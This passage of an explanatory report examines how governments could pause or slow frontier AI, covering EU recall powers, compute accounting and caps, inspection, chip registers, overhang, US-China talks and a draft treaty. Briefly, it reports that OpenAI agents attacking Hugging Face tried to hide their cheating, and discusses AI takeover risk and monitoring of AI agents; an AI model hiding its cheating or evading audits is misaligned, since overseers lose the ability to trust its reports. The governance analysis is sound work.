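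If the plaintiffs won, a judge would have to define the forbidden development, supervise the halt for years and decide when development could resume, without a regulator's staff. The order would bind only the five defendants, so their rivals could continue. The suit may have more effect in its earlier stages. If it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about risk, including some of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers, though a judge might keep much of this material confidential.

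### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act already comes closer to a power to halt AI. It lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and would normally do so in several steps.

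1. It asks the developer for documents, or acts on an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
2. If those are not enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments.
4. It requests a measure. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

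To order safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can express that judgment in words, as Salazar did on drilling, without giving a probability. The developer can comment before the Commission decides and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission judges each model on evidence about that model, which avoids most of the problems with the precursor traits. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when it had about 90 minutes to obey an American letter. However, evaluations and hearings could easily take months.

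The European power also covers much less than Sanders and Casar want. It applies to models on the EU market, and the EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. The Commission could make OpenAI withdraw a model from Europe, but it could not stop a training run in Texas and probably could not stop one in France. A company could obey a recall and keep using the same model to build the next one. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights were free to download.

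## Finding and stopping a forbidden training run

A law against training AI models is only useful if someone can tell when a company breaks it. Within the United States, the largest training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need huge numbers of scarce chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Most of the detailed proposals from late 2026 would let companies keep their chips running and forbid only some uses of them, which is much harder to enforce.

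### What a large run looks like from outside

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Nvidia's H100, a chip AI companies have bought in large numbers since 2023, can in theory perform nearly 10^15 operations a second. In training it performs perhaps 4 × 10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data and for other chips.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

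With 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 29 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. The site would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A utility has to plan for a customer of that size, local officials have to approve the building, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment.

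Few companies could attempt such a run. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that AI's dependence on this narrow supply chain gives governments leverage. A company without its own chips has to rent them from a cloud provider, whose billing records show how many it used and for how long.

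Smaller runs are harder to spot. A run of 10^25 operations, the pause threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, would take 10,000 H100s about a month and draw some 14 megawatts, an ordinary load for a data centre. Newer chips do several times the work of an H100, so the number of chips needed keeps falling. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so an inspector looking only for enormous runs could miss models at the frontier.

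An inspector outside the building also cannot tell what the chips are computing. Training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, so a site's power use can swing sharply, whereas the power used to serve customers rises and falls with their working day. But companies have good reason to smooth out the sharp swings, which strain the grid, so a steady load does not rule out training.

In a complete shutdown, an inspector only has to check that the chips are off, not what they are doing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean closing data centres, which could reopen once the tools were ready. The same is roughly true of a halt within one country,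 though a government can send its own inspectors inside. Closing the data centres would also cut off all their customers, which few governments would accept for long.

### An account of every chip

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed the most detailed scheme for keeping data centres open during a slowdown. Companies would account for all their compute and then limit the share they spend on making models more capable.

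Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips requires an accounting of which chips a company has and how it uses them. Even a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research would fail if the company could run the model on unmonitored chips. An auditor therefore has to check that the known chips are doing what the company claims, and that there are no others.

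The scheme has five steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips. The log records who started the job, the type of chip, the hours used, the model and data involved, and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because a newer chip does more work in an hour. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and estimate how much compute stood idle.
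3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.
5. The company keeps capabilities research below a cap.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an imaginary company. The figures are rounded.

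| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could earn more from its existing models during the slowdown. This makes it easier to win support for the scheme than for a shutdown. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg had already suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving customers.

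The accounts would be of little use if companies could lie in them without serious consequences. Dean and Larsen would start by including the accounts in the safety plans that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They concede that executives could still deceive the auditor, or that staff could hide work from the executives. But they expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to want someone inside the company to check them.

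### Whether auditors could enforce the cap

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then.

If an error of that size amounted to 6% of all a company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the missing 6% would be 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. The accounts could therefore show that a company had shifted most of its effort away from capabilities without ruling out one large forbidden run, so a law that used them would need a separate check on individual runs.

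The auditors also need a legal right of access. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's earlier proposals objected that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so the company could restrict it as soon as an audit threatened to delay training. One pointed out that bank examiners have access by law and can arrive unannounced. The comments are mostly unsigned, but the point is right, and Congress could give AI auditors the same access. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord have no such right, because the Accord is not binding.

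### How much the cap would slow AI

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", very fast progress driven by automated AI research, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published only about six weeks before the start date, which was too soon for anything but a voluntary effort.

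The size of the delay depends on how much progress needs compute rather than researchers. One simple model, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress in methods proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to argue for limits on compute. If a company cut its research compute from 64% of the total to 15% and kept the same labour, progress would continue at about half its former speed:

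(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

The real effect might be larger, because AI agents now do part of the labour and run on the same chips. Tadepalli also thinks compute contributed more to Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR estimated. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to give them more chips for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's 80%. If he is right, restricting chips would slow AI more than METR's estimate suggests.

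However, the cap limits a share of a company's compute rather than an absolute amount. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would match the original 64% after about two years. Buying more chips would therefore undo part of Dean and Larsen's delay, unless the government lowered the cap or limited the chips as well.

One of the measures Amodei prefers is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of this waiting period.

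| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | about a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if it lasted | about 2 weeks to the same point |
| A six-week delay to one pre-training run, with research continuing | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

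These are medians or rough guesses from a group that favours caps. Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain and thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Still, the ranking is plausible. Anthropic kept doing research while it put off pre-training, so it could start in January with better methods than it had in November.

### Objections to a compute cap

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks limits on compute "seem fairly easy to game". But he wants several kinds of limits ready because he expects politicians to become alarmed soon. If nobody has a workable design by then, he thinks they will shut down a company or two, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Leicht would combine limits on compute with safety tests and limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

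Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather make companies wait before using their newest models internally. Lifland and Dean (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap on AI R&D compute is about as good or slightly better. They think the two would work best together, since a cap slows research at once and a waiting period does more in the long run. A reader of the group's August proposals raised two problems with long waiting periods: models would grow stronger for months without evidence from real use about how they behave, and it is hard to say when a model's training has finished.

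Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, questions whether extra safety work has to slow capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a company that divides its chips among capabilities, safety and customers, under a regulator who limits both the service that customers lose and the delay to each new capability. In the main version, the company does extra safety research early and takes the compute for it from customers. This cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

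If Gan is right, Dean and Larsen's proposal shifts compute in the wrong direction, because it would give customers far more. But Gan assumes that safety research reduces the danger fairly reliably and that the regulator will tolerate only a limited delay. Someone who thinks, as Lifland does, that researchers need many years to make advanced AI safe would reject both assumptions. The percentages come from the model and are not forecasts.

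A weaker demand might be easier to win. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that companies promise to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. ptd admits that this is not enough, but thinks it is realistic and would set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause. The commitment would not restrict anything today, because the best models score about 174.

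### Work that is hard to classify

Every version of the plan depends on someone deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more able, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that they cannot give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. One is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which researchers developed partly as a safety technique but which also turned awkward text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A cap with a strict definition would hold back a good deal of safety research, but companies could get around a loose one by relabeling their ordinary work.

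Lifland and colleagues suggested a way around this in August. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would check only that it had published them, which is far easier than checking what the research was for. A company would be reluctant to use the safety share for valuable capabilities research if its rivals could read the results the next day. However, any dual-use methods that slipped through would reach every competitor, including those abroad.

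Serving customers is also hard to separate from training and research. Companies learn from what customers do, and in Dean and Larsen's example, 2% of all compute goes to customer use that later feeds into training. A customer may be another AI developer using the model for its own research. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor would know how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

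Limits on large training runs would slow the use of new methods much more than their discovery, which can happen in small experiments. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all today's language models, and trained the larger of their two main versions in three and a half days on eight chips. An inspector looking for large data centres would not have noticed that run. But companies usually need to test a new method at a larger scale before they rely on it in a product, and the limits would slow that step.

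A halt would also have little effect on models whose developers have already published the weights. Anyone can download such a model and train it further with far fewer chips than the original run needed. A government could forbid new releases, but it could not inspect every machine that holds a copy. This limitation matters more for a pause meant to remove dangerous abilities that people already have than for one meant to prevent the next generation of stronger models.

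AI agents make this harder. One engineer may now start an agent that launches dozens of experiments and further agents, so Dean and Larsen want each log entry to identify both the agent that started a job and the jobs that followed from it. Because the log would have far too many entries for people to read, AI systems would do much of the sorting. The auditor would have to rely on those systems to report honestly on AI agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so a careful auditor would want logs that agents cannot alter.

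### Inspectors, informants and chip registers

Governments already have simpler tools for monitoring dangerous businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. An inspector stationed at an AI company could read internal plans, attend meetings and ask why a project had suddenly taken over thousands of chips. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could learn much of what an inspector would need to know, but they have no power to stop a training run.

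Rewards for whistleblowers would help where records fail. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A large training run involves researchers, data-centre staff and managers, many of whom already worry about the technology. In the July statement, more than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow AI. An executive planning a forbidden run would have to trust everyone who knew about it. Whistleblowing will become a weaker safeguard as AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

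A register of chips would make them harder to hide. Sellers would report each advanced chip they sold, and owners would report where it was and when they resold or scrapped it, much as aircraft owners register planes with the FAA. An auditor could then compare a company's accounts with the register. The register would be most reliable for new chips, since tracing the millions already sold would take time. It would also not show what a chip was being used for.

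Once an inspector has found a forbidden run, the company can halt it in minutes, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer who refuses. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can resume almost where they left off. An order to stop would have to specify what happens to those copies and whether the company may use the partly trained model for anything else.

### Stopping new data centres

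Some politicians would restrict data centres instead. Slotkin's proposed pause includes new ones, and Sanders's bill of March 2026 would stop their construction nationally. Local voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

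A construction halt is easy to enforce because nobody can build a data centre in secret, but it leaves every existing chip running. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days if it used them all. It could also replace old chips with better ones in the same building. A town that refuses a data centre may only move it to the next county, and that is often enough to satisfy the town's voters. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a developer who solved those problems might win them over without making AI any safer.

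The effect over several years could be larger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of tasks AI can complete grows with the compute available for training and experiments. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. The result assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development indefinitely through better software alone. People who fear recursive self-improvement worry that it can, in which case a construction halt would not prevent the outcome they fear.

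The Institute for Progress, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, gives broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash might produce. A ban would do very little to stop a dangerous training run next year. It makes more sense as a supplement to a limit on research, because a company under a percentage cap could otherwise do more research by building more data centres.

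### What builds up during a pause

Critics of a pause often argue that it would only create problems for later, because chips and ideas would accumulate while training stopped and AI would advance suddenly once training resumed. People in the field call this stored potential an overhang.

Suppose that a one-year pause forbids large training runs but nothing else. If a company's stock of chips doubled in that year and its methods became six times as efficient, the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, its next model could use twelve times as much effective compute as its last. Without the pause, the company would have reached that level through several models, and people would have had time to find the faults in each before the next arrived.

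Lifland accepts this argument against pausing only training, and adds that a foreign rival could steal the unused ideas. He therefore proposes slowing research too, which would limit the stock of unused ideas but not the stock of chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the problem of chips against the AI Futures Project's larger plan, under which the United States and China would hold back software while building enormous amounts of compute. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the agreement collapsed, the accumulated chips would make the resulting burst of progress much faster.

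AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a limit on training compute would lead to a jump in AI capabilities only if someone lifted or evaded the limit suddenly and progress could then catch up to roughly where it would have been. Progress may catch up only in part, because companies learn a good deal by training and using large models, and they can't do that while training is on hold. Investors might also buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them. Even if AI caught up completely, people would have had extra time to strengthen their defences.

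Governments can reduce the chance of a sudden surge in AI development by lifting limits gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on each training run. The cap would rise over time at a rate the government could adjust. The essay argues against a complete pause because nobody can time one precisely, and a pause that came and went too early might add nothing to the time available in the most dangerous period, or could even shorten it.

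That is good advice if the legislature controls when the halt ends, but a court can also end one without warning, as Judge Feldman did with the first drilling moratorium. An AI company with idle chips and a year of unused ideas could begin a much larger training run the same day.

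## Whether one country can pause alone

Opponents of an American halt usually argue that China would keep going and take the lead, or that American companies would move abroad and continue. Parts of both arguments can be checked. Whether China would take the lead depends on how far behind its models are and how fast they could improve without American chips or models to learn from. Whether companies would leave depends on how easily they could move their staff and data centres.

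### How far behind China is

Published estimates put the American lead over China at roughly half a year. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Chinese companies were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In August Lifland and colleagues put the lead at four to eight months. These are informed judgments rather than measurements. They may understate the lead, because outsiders mostly see released models and American companies have stronger ones in-house. Chinese companies may too, however.

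Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt. Lifland and colleagues think catching up would take about a year. Both estimates can be consistent with a six-month gap. Chinese companies would close it in six months at their present speed and in twelve at half that speed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much Chinese progress depends on the United States.

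### What China gets from American companies

Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on answers from American models (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered. During a halt, they could keep copying existing American models but would have no better ones to copy. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined government, so racing ahead might give China a stronger model almost as soon as an American company had built it. If companies used a pause to improve security, the United States could have a larger lead afterward.

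A commentary from August 2026, *America First*, goes further and suggests that pacing American models alone might slow progress worldwide without a treaty. It describes this as speculation and acknowledges that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It calls for measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. Without that measurement, the one-year estimate is little more than an educated guess.

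Chinese companies might also respond to a halt by doing more original research, since they would have nobody to copy, and the Chinese government might spend heavily to take advantage of the halt. The stopgap of giving outside customers all of a company's compute would also make American models cheaper and easier for Chinese companies to distil.

Chips are a firmer constraint. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of computing power to American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but bans on chip shipments were. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.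 The shortage had not ended by September 2026, when *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that even chips with an American export licence were not reaching China.

However, some chips still get past the controls through smuggling and loopholes, as Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators argue tighter controls only push China's companies towards self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency takes years, so this is a stronger argument against a long halt than a short one. A halt might also weaken the controls, because American chip makers would sell less at home and press harder for permission to sell to China.

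A chip shortage would probably not stop China from catching up if the frontier stood still. Anthropic's figures for 2026 showed that a model can reach the frontier with a fairly modest training run, which a large Chinese company could manage. The shortage would matter more once China had caught up, because advancing the frontier takes many experiments as well as one big run.

### How long a lone halt could last

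Lifland and colleagues point out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. A safe pause would therefore have to be shorter than the time China needs to catch up, minus the time the United States needs to notice the danger and restart. If noticing and restarting take three months, the limit is nine months if China needs a year to catch up, and three months if it needs only six.

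The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would fit the first case but not the second. A halt until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe would fit neither. Congress could write the limit into the law by ending the moratorium if a Chinese model came within a set margin of the best American one. Testers could check this for Chinese models with publicly available weights, but officials would have to rely on intelligence gathering for models that Chinese companies kept private.

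Even a successful slowdown by one country might leave a great deal of danger. Lifland and colleagues suppose, purely for illustration, that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful American regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. This is why people who expect such high risks want other countries to join the slowdown.

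A country that halted now would use up some of its lead before AI reached its most dangerous stage, when the extra months might be worth more. Members of Lifland's team disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today, but all of them would start a moderate version immediately so that people could learn how to run it.

### Whether companies would leave

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned Congress in June 2025 that the infrastructure for training frontier models could move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. He was arguing for stronger export controls, not against a halt (Clark, 2025), but a domestic ban on training would give developers another reason to move it abroad.

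A company could try to avoid an American pause by shipping its chips abroad or renting others there. It would need a site with enough power, which few countries have to spare. The United Arab Emirates is one candidate, since OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The American government could do a lot to prevent such a move. It can require licences to export chips and model weights, and Congress can extend a law to what American companies do abroad if it states this clearly in the law. To escape such a law, a company would have to stop being American, and it might lose its American customers.

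Staff can move abroad more easily. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, so the government has some power over its own citizens abroad. It cannot stop foreign researchers from going home, though companies would try hard to keep them through a short pause.

The 2010 drilling halt is an encouraging precedent. Judge Feldman expected rigs to leave the Gulf of Mexico, but most stayed, even though such rigs are usually built to move. The start-ups that looked abroad for places to edit embryos needed only a clinic and a small team. A frontier AI company is much harder to relocate than a rig or one of those start-ups. A short halt would probably drive few companies out, while a permanent ban would give investors a reason to build the next company in another country.

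### What Amodei and Trump want from China

Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping it short of chips. In September he proposed coordination with authoritarian governments but warned that compliance would be hard to verify. In November he restated the proposal as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". A year earlier, his company, Anthropic, had told senators in testimony by Chhabra (2025) that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese companies, but the complaints from Chinese executives support its claim.

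The two aims support each other up to a point, since a larger lead makes a slowdown less risky. But they also conflict, because China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept it behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate. To keep China in an agreement for years, the United States would probably also have to offer something, most obviously access to chips.

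In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what abilities China would lead in, by how much, and how that lead would turn into military power, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China has accepted being one or two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner.

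A lead of a few months would matter enormously if AI could soon improve itself very quickly. But that is also when losing control of AI is most likely, so anyone who fears a brief Chinese lead because of this has a strong reason to want both countries to slow down. If progress stays gradual, pausing alone would do a country less harm, but there would also be less reason to pause.

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country led China "by a lot" and promised not to stifle an industry that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If the lead is that large, the United States has more room to pause than Lifland and colleagues think. Trump's argument is stronger against a permanent limit than against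 a short one.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Three days after that speech, Trump and President Xi Jinping reached their first written AI agreement of the year. They had discussed AI in Beijing in May, but Stan reports that nobody signed anything. In July, Reuters reported plans for the first official AI dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators from both countries then discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit.

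Under the September agreement, the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese statement says "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

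US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence without settling what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

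The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that mentions this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

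| Subject | Date | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | Written statements from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written statements from both governments |
| Joint guardrails | November | Trump's remarks, without details |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | November | Bessent's interview |

None of this limits what either country may train. A halt would need at least a definition of the forbidden work, a way to check compliance and a consequence for cheating, and the published terms contain none of these. Chips and export controls also remain unresolved, according to the journalist Michelle Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting.

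The incident channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers by mistake, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 for much the same purpose, nine years before they signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles.

### The draft international agreement

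The MIRI draft is a serious attempt to write the missing rules. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, start as the only members of its governing council, and try to bring in every other country. The limits would depend on how much computation a training run uses.

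| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free of controls |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit on computation is very low. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used more than 900 times as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 had already used about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

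Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run on them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore do a small run, but a run large enough to be forbidden would be impractical.

Better methods would gradually make that limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After three years, those 16 chips would need about 67 days, instead of five years, to match a model trained with 10^24 operations today. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they would need little more than a week. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead to more capable general AI or make the rules harder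 to verify. This ban is the most intrusive part of the draft.

Inspection would work in several stages.

1. Intelligence agencies and police find the existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, power use, informants and inspections at suspected sites.
2. Officials track new chips from the factory, including those from China's growing production.
3. Inspectors get continuing physical access to the monitored sites and check whether the chips are training models or only running them. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of these visits.
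4. Governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.
5. In permitted medium-sized runs, inspectors allow only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest secret research.

Countries that refused to join would first lose access to chips and the machines that make them. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its efforts. That wording could allow sabotage or even a military strike. The threat of such measures might deter a small country, but using them against China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers. The agreement therefore depends on both countries continuing to support it.

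### Doubts about the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full limits. They also admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That may be true, but anyone who rejects their forecast of superintelligence has little reason to accept international monitoring of researchers.

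The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include a research field with years of success in making AI safe and a settled consensus about the methods. No single person or body would be responsible for producing that consensus.

Another weakness is that the chips would still exist, so a government that left the agreement could start a huge training run before others had time to react. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. Lifland and colleagues also worry about the stockpile and have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which is intended to remove the excess chips from the race if an agreement collapsed.

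The most damaging problem is that the draft dates from November 2025. The draft warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. By August 2026 Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, by the company's own estimate. By that reasoning, inspectors would now need to know what existing models are doing, which is far more invasive than looking for training runs. Sixteen H100s are also enough to run many large models whose weights are free to download, so some AI research by models could continue without any monitoring.

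### What a rival government could verify

Governments have halted dangerous work without much trust when each could see what the others were doing. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. They had no inspectors in each other's countries, but they could detect large explosions from far away. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in 1960. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which were fairly easy to detect, but still allowed underground tests.

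Biological weapons are the opposite case. The convention that banned them in 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing it. Much of the equipment also had peaceful uses, so outsiders could not tell what scientists were making just by looking at their buildings.

A government could verify some parts of a rival's AI pause more easily than others. It could confirm that the rival had switched off its large data centres, but it could not easily tell what a running data centre was computing. It could track chips made outside China, but no one could count the chips made in China unless factories there admitted inspectors.

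A domestic audit is easier than verifying a treaty because the government wants to catch a company that breaks the rules, can demand its records and can protect an employee who reports it. Under a treaty, the government itself may be cheating. An engineer who exposed a secret Chinese project would risk prison, and either country's military might refuse to let foreign inspectors near its chips. Access detailed enough to show what a chip is computing could also help an inspector steal the model.

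The Institute for Progress recommended in August that American officials use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Engineers from both countries could begin by testing inspection methods on a small data centre that holds no secrets. Both governments could run these tests without first agreeing to slow down, and the results would show whether a later halt could leave the data centres running.
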